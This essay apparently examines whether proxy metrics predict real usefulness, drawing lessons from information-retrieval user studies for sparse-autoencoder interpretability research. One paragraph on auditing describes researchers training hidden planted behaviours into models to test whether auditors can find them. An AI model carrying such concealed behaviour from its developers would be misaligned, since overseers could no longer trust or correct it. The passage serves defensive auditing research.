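# Do proxy metrics predict usefulness? Lessons from information retrieval for interpretability and alignment research

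## What is a proxy metric, and how can one be validated?

A proxy metric is an easily measured score that researchers use in place of an outcome they care about. Fields that build tools tend to need one because measuring the outcome every time somebody changes the tool would take too long or cost too much. Information retrieval, the study of search engines, aims to help people find what they are looking for. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, aims to help people predict and control those models. Both fields mostly use tests that don't involve a person trying to finish a task. Information retrieval researchers run stored queries through a search engine and compare the results with a stored set of correct answers. Interpretability researchers measure how accurately a method rebuilds a model's internal numbers, or how well a written explanation of one part of a model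 predicts when that part becomes active.

A proxy metric works as long as it ranks tools in the same order as the outcome it stands in for. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains why this matters for sparse autoencoders, a family of interpretability tools. Researchers improve them by comparing small design changes, such as a different penalty during training. They use proxy metrics to justify each new design, and later work builds on the designs that score best. If the metrics rank designs well, the small gains add up. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

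Researchers cannot tell which of these is happening from the proxy scores alone. They also have to measure downstream usefulness at least once and compare it with the scores. Downstream usefulness is how much a method helps a person or system complete a real task. Search researchers began making this comparison more than twenty years ago, but interpretability researchers have started only recently.

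### Test collections

The standard way of scoring search engines comes from experiments that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon ran at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. According to *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (Sauter, Gasser and colleagues, 2024), he was first concerned with indexing languages, the systems of subject terms under which a library files its holdings. His work led to a method in which researchers fix a set of documents and a set of questions, then record by hand which documents answer each question. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,400 documents in the collection, with complete judgments for 225 questions, which makes 315,000 pairs of document and question. The judging was laborious but had to be done only once. Afterwards, anyone could test a new method on the same material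 and compare its score with everyone else's.

Researchers call such a package a test collection. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) describes it as a set of documents, a set of search needs, and a function that maps each need to the documents that satisfy it. The function consists of relevance judgments, which are assessors' decisions about whether a document answers a query. A program scores a search system by comparing its results with these judgments. This is called offline evaluation, or "batch" evaluation in older papers, because no user is present.

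Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which began work on the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, in 1991. This annual event applies the Cranfield method to collections far too large to judge in full, so assessors judge only a pool of documents that the participating systems ranked near the top. Even then, the judging for a typical TREC task takes about six contractors two to four weeks, so a proxy metric that takes little work to use can still take a lot of work to set up.

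The method also rests on assumptions, which Soboroff lists. The documents and search needs stay fixed, relevance means being on the right topic, and one document's relevance does not depend on any other's. Each need has a single query, answered by a single ranked list, and the assessors' judgments stand for those of the users. Real searching breaks most of these assumptions. Someone who has just read an article gains little from a near-copy of it in second place, yet the answer key counts both as relevant. Someone who gets poor results types a different query, but the test collection does not account for a second attempt. Various TREC tasks have relaxed one assumption or another, but the basic design persists, and wherever an assumption fails, the score can misrepresent the searcher's success.

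### Average precision and nDCG

The Cranfield experiments also gave the field its two basic measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returns. Neither is enough alone, because raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a system can reach full recall by returning every document, but with very low precision.

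Average precision (AP) combines both into one number and rewards a system for placing relevant documents early. It is calculated by taking the precision up to and including each relevant document in the ranked list, adding these values, and dividing by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. Suppose a collection holds three documents relevant to a query, and a system places them at ranks 1, 3 and 5.

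| Rank | Relevant? | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | no | |
| 3 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | no | |
| 5 | yes | 3/5 |

AP is then (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.756. Moving the second relevant document from rank 3 to rank 2 raises AP to 0.867, and placing all three at ranks 1, 2 and 3 raises it to 1. AP also reflects recall, because the divisor counts every relevant document in the collection, including any the system didn't return. If the original ranking had missed a fourth relevant document, the sum would be the same but the divisor would be four, and AP would fall to 0.567. MAP is the mean of AP over all the queries in a collection, and was for many years a standard single-number summary of a system's performance.

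AP uses only yes-or-no relevance judgements. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) can also use grades, such as 0 for useless and 3 for excellent. In its simplest form, it divides the grade at rank i by log2(i + 1), so that lower-ranked results count for less, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the highest total that any ordering of the documents could give. For the list above, with every relevant document graded 1, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.387 = 1.887. The best possible ordering gives 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so nDCG is 0.885.

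One list therefore gets 0.756 on one metric and 0.885 on the other. These scores become meaningful when researchers compare systems on the same collection with the same metric. Both formulas are also based on a guess that readers' attention fades down the page at a certain rate. AP gives the list 0.756 regardless of what the reader needs. For a reader who needs one good document, the list is perfect, because they can stop at rank 1. A lawyer who must see every relevant case has to read to at least rank 5, and even then can't know that there are no more to find.

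### What interpretability researchers measure

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's internal activity, usually called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers, and each list has 2,304 numbers. Everything the model computes about a text passes through these lists, but the individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A single number may rise when the text is about any of several unrelated subjects.

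Researchers therefore look for features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing it must affect what the model does about the concept. In practice the structure is nearly always a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all 2,304 numbers. A common hypothesis is that models can store many more features than there are numbers in each list because only a few features are active at any moment.

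A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It takes one list of internal activity, x, and works in two steps. An encoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original from z, by adding up one direction for every entry that is not zero. Call the result x̂. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

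where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 entries, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Researchers call these entries features too, which is convenient and a little misleading. Whether an SAE's entries match the features that the model itself uses is the open question, and nobody has a list of the model's own features to check them against.

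The field therefore uses substitutes. The oldest is reconstruction error, often given as explained variance, where 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. Researchers can learn more by putting the reconstructed activity back into the model and measuring how much worse the model gets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that when this was done to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

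Sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, is itself a proxy, since researchers assume that a description with fewer parts is easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this holds when an SAE is trained for sparsity. In one of their examples, an SAE has a feature for words that begin with "e" and another for the word "elephant". Both should activate on "elephant", but training can save one activation by turning off the first feature on that word. The first feature then represents "begins with e, except elephant", which improves sparsity but makes the feature harder to understand.

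The automated interpretability score measures more directly how well a feature can be explained. In the procedure Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages activate the feature. The score is the fraction of correct predictions. Wang and colleagues call this "average precision", but their formula is for accuracy, which is a different metric from the average precision (AP) used in search research. A high score means that the description can be used to predict when the feature fires, but it doesn't show whether the firing affects what the model being studied writes next.

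A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict a label for a concept they have chosen, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a review is positive. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may not use it, because information left over from earlier processing can remain in a layer without affecting anything later. A flexible enough probe can also learn patterns unrelated to the concept. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. SAE researchers use a variant called sparse probing, in which the probe is given only a handful of SAE features. High accuracy then suggests that the SAE has concentrated the concept in a few features.

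Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its internal activity while it generates text. Wang and colleagues write this as replacing the activity x with x + αmv, where v is the feature's direction, m is a typical size for that feature (such as its largest observed activation) and α is a strength the researcher picks. Turning up a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model mention cake. A second language model then gives the output 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: whether the concept appears, whether the text still follows the user's instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so points of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the score zero.

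Auditing is the task closest to what many people want to use interpretability for. An auditor checks a model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about. To test auditors, researchers train a hidden habit, called a planted behaviour, into a model and see who finds it. The natural measure of a tool is uplift, which is how much more often auditors succeed with the tool than without it on the same task. If auditors find the planted behaviour in 70% of attempts with a tool and in 50% without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Barez and colleagues similarly define the usefulness of an explanation as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. They add that such studies are expensive, and researchers use cheaper scores for that reason.

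### Reliability, validity and usefulness

People who call a metric good may mean that it is reliable, valid or useful. A reliable metric gives the same object the same score each time. A valid metric tracks a truth that is known independently. A useful metric predicts success at a task. A metric can have one of these properties without having the next.

Reliability is the easiest property to test. Chanin took one publicly available SAE and ran the tests of SAEBench, the field's standard collection of SAE metrics, five times each with different random choices. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 and varied by about half a percent of that value. An unreliable metric is of little use, because a score that changes from run to run cannot consistently predict an outcome. But reliability alone does not validate a metric. The size of an SAE's file on disk is perfectly repeatable,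 and Chanin notes that even an arbitrary function of an SAE's output would pass if it gave the same result each time.

Validity is harder to test because it requires knowing the true features, and nobody knows those for a real language model. Researchers therefore use synthetic data, which they build from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by mixing about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on the data. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, where some features are far more common than others, all four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, which would normally be considered decent. Yet one kind recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Explained variance was therefore almost the same for SAEs that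 differed nearly fivefold in feature recovery, which it was supposed to stand for. The SAEs also recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect a rare behaviour.

When there is no ground truth to compare against, researchers can still check whether a metric's score drops when something is clearly missing. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real models by training SAEs with one component stuck at, or close to, its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE trained as usual and could still pick up real patterns in the text, but an SAE can evidently get most of a high score without the learning that the researchers blocked. So although this metric gives almost the same score when repeated, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found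 the right features.

In search research, Ellen Voorhees of TREC showed in 1998 that assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, but that these disagreements hardly affect the ranking of systems. Soboroff, also at TREC, and two colleagues wanted to know how far the judgments could deteriorate before the ranking broke down. In 2001 they replaced the judgments with random picks from the pooled documents, and the best systems then looked like the worst.

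Two other researchers later worked out why. In one year's TREC data, a relevant document appeared in the results of 11 systems on average, and an irrelevant one in the results of 3. Scoring with randomly picked documents therefore penalized the very best systems, which find relevant documents that the others miss, along with the very worst, whose wrong results no other system shares. The score measured how closely a system's results resembled those of other systems. It could be computed without trouble, but it was misleading about the top systems, which researchers look at first.

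A metric's usefulness depends on a task, but researchers' checklists for metrics do not always include one. Chanin lists five properties of a good SAE metric. It should track the truth where the truth is known, rise during training, give the same score on a repeat run, separate different SAEs by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way when a setting that should not matter is changed. All five concern reliability or validity rather than usefulness for a task. The framework of Barez and colleagues includes stability and several causal tests, but also what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting the model's behaviour or repairing an error.

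A metric can also be useful without being valid. An engineer who only wants to steer a model could be content with a score that reliably picks out directions that steer well, whether or not those directions match anything the model uses in its own computation. Relying on such a score would be riskier in auditing, where the goal is to learn what the model is doing.

### Comparing two rankings

To test whether a proxy predicts an outcome, researchers rank a set of systems by each and measure how well the two rankings agree. Search researchers usually use Kendall's tau, which compares the rankings on every pair of systems. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same system ahead, and disagrees otherwise. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings, and is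 around 0 for unrelated rankings.

Suppose the proxy ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E and the outcome ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs, the two rankings order two differently (A and B, D and E) and the other eight the same way, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. When two systems tie, a variant called tau-b adjusts the divisor so that tied pairs do not bring the result closer to zero.

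If there are no ties, the share of pairs on which the rankings agree is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that the proxy picks the better of two systems 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some papers instead report Spearman's rho, which takes into account how far apart each system's two ranks are. Rho is 0.8 for the same two rankings, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

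Tau also gives every swap equal weight. In the example, the proxy ranks A first but B is the best system, so a team that adopts the top scorer adopts the wrong one. Had the outcome ranking been A, C, B, E, D, tau would still be 0.6, but the team would have chosen correctly. For this reason, Soboroff mentions versions of tau that give more weight to the top of the ranking. He also mentions the idea of counting a swap only if the two systems differ by more than chance.

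Wang and colleagues applied the measure to interpretability. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, ranked them by automated interpretability score and by steering score, and found a tau-b of about 0.298 between the two rankings. Leaving ties aside, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs. This is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing between two particular SAEs. The steering score is also a proxy, though one closer to the task, because it comes from a language model grading short generated texts.

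## Do higher relevance scores make people better at finding things?

When researchers report that one search engine scores higher than another on a test collection, they imply that people would also do better with it. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes a collection and its metric as a simulation of people using a search system. To check the simulation, researchers have people do the same search tasks with both engines and measure what those people find or how long they take. Several groups did this between 2000 and 2010. The first few found no clear benefit from the higher-scoring engine, while later ones found a benefit under some conditions.

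### Hersh and colleagues' experiment

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) compared two ways of weighting words when a search engine ranks documents. The baseline, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if it appears often in a document and rarely in the rest of the collection. The newer scheme, Okapi, also limits how much a document gains by repeating a word. Both ran in the same search program with the same interface, so only the order of the results differed.

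The researchers first chose their newer scheme offline by testing several weighting schemes on a collection of *Financial Times* articles. They used 14 topics (TREC's name for written descriptions of what somebody wants to know) from two earlier years. The baseline had a MAP of 0.213, and the best version of Okapi reached 0.385, which is 81% higher.

Then 12 librarians and 12 graduate students searched the same articles on six new topics. Each person used each system for three topics and had 20 minutes per topic. One topic asked which countries import Cuban sugar, and searchers had to save at least one document for each country they could find. Searchers were scored on instance recall, the share of all known answers covered by the documents they saved. It averaged 0.39 with Okapi and 0.33 with the baseline, an improvement of 18.2%. The p-value was 0.226, so if the two systems were equally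 good for searchers, a difference at least this large would still occur about 23% of the time. Hersh and colleagues concluded that "batch and user searching experiments do not give the same results".

### Why the result is hard to interpret

The 81% gain came from topics the searchers never saw. When Hersh and colleagues scored both systems on the six topics the searchers did use, MAP rose only 17.6%, from 0.275 to 0.324. Most of the offline advantage was therefore missing on the new topics, regardless of who searched. The researchers suggest the gain shrank because the new topics had about three times as many relevant documents, which gave the baseline a better chance. It probably also shrank because they had picked this version of Okapi for scoring highest on the 14 earlier topics, and the top scorer on a small sample usually owes part of its lead to luck.

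The offline gain was 17.6% and the user gain was 18.2%, which looks more like a successful prediction than a failed one. The close match is partly a coincidence, since average precision and instance recall are on different scales and need not rise by the same percentage. Still, it is hard to argue from these averages that searchers did not get the benefit that the offline gain suggested.

The results for individual topics are less favourable to the proxy.

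| Topic | Relevant documents | AP, baseline | AP, Okapi | Change | Did searchers do better with Okapi? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408i | 71 | 0.587 | 0.627 | +7% | no clear difference |
| 414i (Cuban sugar) | 16 | 0.205 | 0.285 | +39% | yes |
| 428i (falling birth rates) | 40 | 0.055 | 0.229 | +319% | no clear difference |
| 431i | 161 | 0.469 | 0.569 | +21% | no clear difference |
| 438i | 206 | 0.286 | 0.212 | −26% | no clear difference |
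| 446i | 58 | 0.050 | 0.022 | −57% | no clear difference |

All of the searchers' gain came from the question about Cuban sugar. For one topic to raise the average by 0.06, people using Okapi must have found about four more of the twelve countries. Average precision quadrupled on the birth-rate question and fell on two other topics, but searchers' results didn't improve on the first or worsen on the other two. Only about a dozen people searched each topic with each system, so these comparisons are noisy. Hersh and colleagues couldn't explain why the sugar question stood out, but they noted that it had by far the fewest relevant documents, which could have amplified chance differences in how people searched.

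The study had so few topics and searchers that it would probably have missed a real benefit of moderate size. A very rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true difference in instance recall could be anywhere between a loss of 0.05 and a gain of 0.17. That range includes both no benefit and an improvement of half the baseline. The experiment is therefore about as good an example of too little data as of a failed proxy.

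The researchers interpreted their results cautiously. They had tested one type of searching with only six queries, and said the results called into question whether offline scores should be treated as a definitive assessment. They also warned that someone who compared only the two averages might conclude that better offline scores do help users, without noticing that the whole difference came from one topic. The choice of system did not reliably predict success, but people who saved more documents and opened more of them in full found more answers.

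### Simpler tasks

The next experiments used more ordinary tasks than finding every country that imports Cuban sugar. Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, had 24 people look up the answers to six factual questions. According to Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, the two systems had MAPs of 0.27 and 0.35, and people did not answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring one. The gap in MAP, about 30%, was wider than in the earlier experiment, but both experiments used only six topics.

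Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, tested even simpler tasks because they thought it perhaps unsurprising that precision-based metrics had failed to predict success at complicated ones. Their experiment had 30 people and 50 topics, and used lists of results constructed at five levels of MAP, from 0.55 to 0.95, instead of results from real search engines. In one task, people had to find a single relevant document as quickly as possible. In the other, they had five minutes to find as many as they could. MAP had no significant relationship with the time people took in the first task and only a weak one with the number of documents they found in the second. These results are harder to explain by a shortage of topics or a small gap between systems.

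Tunkelang (2008), in *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation*, used the study to question whether MAP tracks anything users care about, but a reader of his blog objected that people were searching in a laboratory for things somebody else had told them to find. The reader added that the best systems in TREC's standard task typically reach a MAP of only 0.30 to 0.35, so even the worst lists in the experiment were much better than usual. Tunkelang conceded that the study could be wrong even though he liked it.

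The criticism about MAP matters because average precision is very sensitive near the top of its range. In the earlier example with three relevant documents, moving the last one from rank 5 to rank 3 raises AP from 0.867 to 1. Someone who wants one document will not notice the difference, because the first two results are relevant either way. The critic added that going from 0.25 to 0.35 takes much more reordering. Turpin and Scholer's experiment therefore shows that MAP is a poor guide to quick searches among very good lists, but it is weaker evidence about the range where real engines compete.

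Tunkelang wanted researchers to use user studies to find out which metrics to trust, and then keep using those metrics offline on test collections. One of his examples was a search for something the collection does not contain, where the best outcome is for the person to realise this quickly and confidently. Average precision cannot measure that, because its formula divides by the number of relevant documents, which is zero.

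### Matching the metric to the task

Turpin and Scholer later attributed their result to using the wrong metric. MAP takes recall into account, but recall doesn't matter to someone who needs only one document. Their 2009 paper, *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, therefore tested precision at rank 1, which depends only on whether the first result is relevant.

Scholer and Turpin asked people to imagine that their boss urgently needed a useful document on some topic. Participants typed a query and received a list prepared in advance. The lists for a topic differed only in the first result, which TREC's assessors had judged irrelevant, relevant or highly relevant. The other nine positions always had the same pattern of relevance. The analysis covered searches by 37 people on 24 topics, and this time the offline score did predict the outcome. The median time to save a useful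 document was 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 81 seconds when it was relevant and 70 seconds when it was highly relevant. The difference between irrelevant and relevant was not statistically significant (p = 0.099), yet it is the only one of these differences that most metrics based on yes-or-no judgments reflect, because they treat relevant and highly relevant documents as the same.

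These differences are between lists where the first result is always good and lists where it is always bad, whereas real engines differ only in how often it is good. Suppose one engine puts a highly relevant document first in 70% of searches, another does so in 60%, and both put an irrelevant one first the rest of the time. The mean times in the experiment were 98 seconds with a highly relevant document first and 118 seconds with an irrelevant one, so the better engine would save people about two seconds per search on average. A user study would need a great many searches to detect a difference that small.

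Scholer and Turpin also found that many participants judged relevance differently from the assessors. They classed 19 of the 37 as "generous" because these people accepted more than half of the officially irrelevant documents they opened. A relevant first result saved the generous group only about 3 seconds, compared with 15 or 16 seconds for the others. The groups are small, and the researchers formed them afterwards from the same searches they timed. Even so, it makes sense that relevance judgments predict little for people who are happy with documents the assessors rejected. In *The Psychophysics of Search*, Scholer (2012) concluded that researchers should not report one metric and expect it to reflect search behaviour in general.

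*Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) also reports a strong relationship between precision and human performance, in tightly controlled tasks with interfaces that allowed limited interaction. Scholer and Turpin's participants could not change their query either. These restrictions may help explain the clearer results, because they prevented much of what people normally do when a search engine performs badly.

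### How searchers compensate

People who get poor results can try different words, read further down the list or examine the results more carefully. If this works, they find as much as they would have with a better engine, and a study that counts only what they found will show no difference. The experiment with six factual questions gives some evidence of this. *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008) points out that people using the weaker system in that experiment answered the same proportion of questions correctly but submitted three times as many queries.

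Smith and Kantor tested the idea by making Google's results worse. They asked 36 people to find "good information sources" on 12 topics, with no time limit and a $40 prize for whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone had normal results for the first four topics. For the next four, a control group kept the normal results, while a second group got results starting from Google's 300th, presented as the top 20. A third group usually got the same poor results, but occasionally got a list starting from Google's 1st or 120th. Compared with the control group, the share of known good sources that appeared on people's screens fell by 14 percentage points in the second group and by 17 points in the third.

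Neither group found significantly fewer good sources than the control group or took significantly longer, but both changed how they searched. People with consistently poor results typed queries faster. Both groups also marked a much larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens, about 37 percentage points more relative to the control group. Smith and Kantor think that people scanned the lists more carefully when good results were rare, but they acknowledge that people with plenty of good results may simply have stopped marking them after a few. People also didn't compensate fully, since a larger share of what the second group marked was bad.

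Smith and Kantor's data do not establish their claim that searchers with degraded systems were equally successful. The second group found 0.6 fewer good sources per search than expected from the control group, with a standard error of 0.4. The average across the whole experiment was only 1.7 good sources per search. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.4 sources to a gain of about 0.2. Searchers clearly adapted, but they may still have found considerably fewer good sources. Adapting also takes effort, which a count of sources leaves out but which might affect which engine people prefer when they see results side by side.

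### How different the systems have to be

In *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) studied how much better a search engine must be before people benefit. They hired 33 people and later excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Each person was given questions with many answers, such as which US states and territories hold caucuses rather than primaries, along with a ranked list of passages from news articles. They had to highlight a passage for each different answer and could take as long as they liked.

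To control the quality of search results, the researchers started with the output of a good search system and corrected its mistakes at random until it reached a chosen score. They used a metric called bpref, which in this experiment was the average share of irrelevant text that ranks below a piece of relevant text. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.98. The average time per topic fell from 58 minutes with the worst results to 40 with the best, and the share of answers that people found rose from 0.38 to 0.56.

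The share of answers found per minute rose steeply as the score went from 0.50 to 0.60, stayed almost flat until 0.90, and then rose steeply again. Allan and colleagues' own system averaged 0.62 across all topics and 0.72 on the easier ones, so it was already in the flat range. A team could raise such a system's score considerably without making people noticeably more productive. Allan and colleagues suggested working on hard topics instead, where their system averaged only 0.47 and moderate improvements might help.

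The exact shape of this curve is uncertain. Only eight of the 45 topics appeared at the lowest level and 23 at the highest, so some of the differences between levels may be differences between topics. But the researchers saw the same trends when they analysed easy and hard topics separately. People found little more than half of the answers even with nearly perfect lists. Some evidently stopped too early, but the shortfall may also be partly due to the answer key. The two annotators who prepared each topic differed by 7.8 answers on average, when a typical topic had about 13.

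Al-Maskari and colleagues obtained the most favourable result for test collections. They ran 56 TREC topics through three search engines and, for each topic, labelled the engine with the highest average precision (AP) "good" and the one with the lowest "bad". The gap was large, as the good systems averaged an AP of 0.20 and the bad ones 0.05. Each of 56 students searched eight topics, four with each kind of system, and could submit as many queries as they liked within seven minutes. They saved 3.37 relevant documents per topic with the good system and 2.21 with the bad one. With the good system, they also found their first relevant document sooner and needed fewer queries.

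The researchers then sorted the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap in AP. The advantage was smaller in the groups with smaller gaps.

| AP, bad system | AP, good system | Relevant documents saved, bad system | Relevant documents saved, good system | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.16 | 5.00 | below 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 4.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 2.49 | 0.05 |
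| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 1.98 | 0.11 |

When they sorted the topics by relative gap instead, the advantage was no longer significant in the group where the good system's AP was only about 30% higher. The two experiments with 24 searchers had gaps no larger than this, so their null results are unsurprising.

Al-Maskari and colleagues conclude that test collections can predict how well people search. Their data support this for large differences between systems, with some reservations. Their "good system" used whichever of three engines was best on each topic, so it doesn't correspond to any real engine. They also counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had judged it relevant, so the same judgments determined both the engine's score and the searcher's success, which tends to make the two agree. When they counted every saved document as relevant, the good system was still ahead over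 all 56 topics, by 5.31 documents to 3.96, but the difference was no longer significant within groups of 14.

Other metrics also predicted people's performance better than average precision did. Across the 112 combinations of topic and system, average precision had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of relevant documents saved, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Precision over the first 200 results had a correlation of 0.62. The time people took to find their first relevant document was most closely related to precision over the first 10 results. This fits Scholer and Turpin's explanation, since a different metric best predicted performance on each task.

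The studies differ in so many ways that the size of the gap cannot explain all of their results.

| Study | People | Topics | Quality of the systems compared | What searchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues | 24 | 6 | MAP 0.28 and 0.32 | 18% more answers, not significant |
| Turpin and Hersh | 24 | 6 | MAP 0.27 and 0.35 | no significant difference in questions answered |
| Allan and colleagues | 33 | 45 | bpref 0.50 to 0.98 | faster and more complete, but little change from 0.60 to 0.90 |
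| Turpin and Scholer | 30 | 50 | MAP 0.55 to 0.95 | no faster at finding one document, slightly better at finding many |
| Smith and Kantor | 36 | 12 | normal and degraded Google results | no significant difference in good sources found |
| Al-Maskari and colleagues | 56 | 56 | AP 0.05 and 0.20 | about 50% more relevant documents |

Smith and Kantor found no significant loss even though their degraded systems were very poor, perhaps because people could keep trying new queries for as long as they wanted. When the gap between engines is small, a null result may mean that the better engine doesn't help people, or that it helps too little to detect with a few dozen searchers. Al-Maskari and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no effect because people vary widely in how they search and in what they accept as relevant, which adds noise. Search researchers often report gains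 of only a few percent in MAP, and none of these experiments was large enough to show whether gains of that size help anyone.

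## Why do side-by-side and click tests agree with relevance scores more often?

Researchers can detect much smaller differences between search engines if each person compares both engines on the same query. They can show two lists of results side by side and ask which is better, or merge the lists and count the clicks on each engine's results. In both kinds of test, people usually favour the engine with the higher relevance score, even when the gap in scores is much smaller than in most of the experiments with search tasks.

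### Choosing between two lists

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, paid 296 online workers to compare results that ten research groups had submitted to a TREC web search task. The study covered 30 topics and 19 runs (a run is one system's results for all the topics) and cost just under $60. Each topic was a broad or ambiguous query with several subtopics, different things that someone typing it might want. A worker saw the query, one subtopic and the top ten results from each of two systems. They could choose either list, call them equally good, or say neither was relevant. About eight workers voted on each comparison. One comparison in five was a trap, in which one list answered an unrelated query, and the researchers threw out all the answers of anyone who failed a trap.

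Workers agreed with nDCG on 65% of 247 pairs of lists, disagreed on 27% and were tied on the rest. The researchers had made the test difficult by pairing only lists with the same number of relevant documents for the topic as a whole. Agreement was 70% for pairs with an above-average gap in nDCG and 62% for the others, but the difference was not significant.

Some of the agreement came from easy cases. In about half of the pairs, one list had nothing relevant to the subtopic, and workers agreed with nDCG on 72% of these. The choice of metric mattered only when both lists contained something relevant.

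| Metric | What it rewards | Pairs it could separate, out of 128 | Workers agreed | Workers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG | many relevant documents, placed early | 125 | 58% | 34% |
| Expected reciprocal rank | the same, with less credit after the first | 125 | 61% | 30% |
| Reciprocal rank | an early first relevant document | 115 | 62% | 29% |
| Precision at 10 | many relevant documents in the top ten | 88 | 49% | 42% |

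Precision at 10 did little better than chance, with 43 agreements and 37 disagreements. It ignores the order of the results, which workers evidently cared about. The comparison may also have put precision at 10 at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had matched the lists on a count nearly the same as the one it uses.

The workers' comments suggest that they sometimes preferred a list because it included a particular page, and none of these metrics can measure that. Of 1,307 comments explaining a preference, 265 mentioned a specific link the worker wanted to see, such as the ESPN home page. The answer key only recorded whether a page was relevant, so a list with the page workers wanted could score the same as a list with an obscure substitute.

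### Merging two lists and counting clicks

People don't normally read two lists of results at once. Interleaving is a way of comparing engines while people search as usual. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, used a version that works like two captains picking teams:

1. A coin toss decides which engine picks first. That engine puts its top result at the head of a merged list.
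2. The other engine adds its highest result that is not already in the list.
3. The engines toss again and repeat the two picks until the list is long enough.
4. The user sees the merged list and clicks as usual. Each click counts for the engine that picked the result.
5. The engine with more clicked results wins that search. If they are level, the search doesn't count.

Suppose engine A ranks pages P, Q, R and engine B ranks Q, S, P. A wins the first coin toss and adds P, then B adds Q. B wins the second toss and adds S, then A adds R because P and Q are already there. The user sees P, Q, S, R, and if they click Q and S, B wins the comparison. People tend to click whatever is near the top, so the coin tosses give both engines an equal chance of the best positions.

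Radlinski and Craswell tested five pairs of ranking methods from a commercial search engine. They had relevance judgments for about 12,000 queries and collected around 200,000 searches with clicks for each pair. The gap between the two methods in a pair ranged from 0.01 to 1.4 points of nDCG on a scale of 100.

On random samples of 50 to 200 judged queries, the usual size of a TREC collection, nDCG agreed with the developers' expectation of which method was better only 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the pair of methods. A reliable answer took about 5,000 judged queries for the three pairs with larger gaps and over 10,000 for the two with smaller gaps. Interleaving needed more queries, reaching about 95% reliability after 50,000 searches, but a busy search engine gets that many without paying anyone to judge documents.

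The click tests and relevance scores mostly agreed. The difference in nDCG between two methods correlated at 0.88 with the winner's margin in clicks, compared with 0.69 for MAP and 0.66 for precision over the first five results. Each correlation uses only five data points, so this is weak evidence that nDCG is the best of the three. For the pair with almost identical nDCG, users' clicks significantly favoured one method, while MAP and precision were higher for the other.

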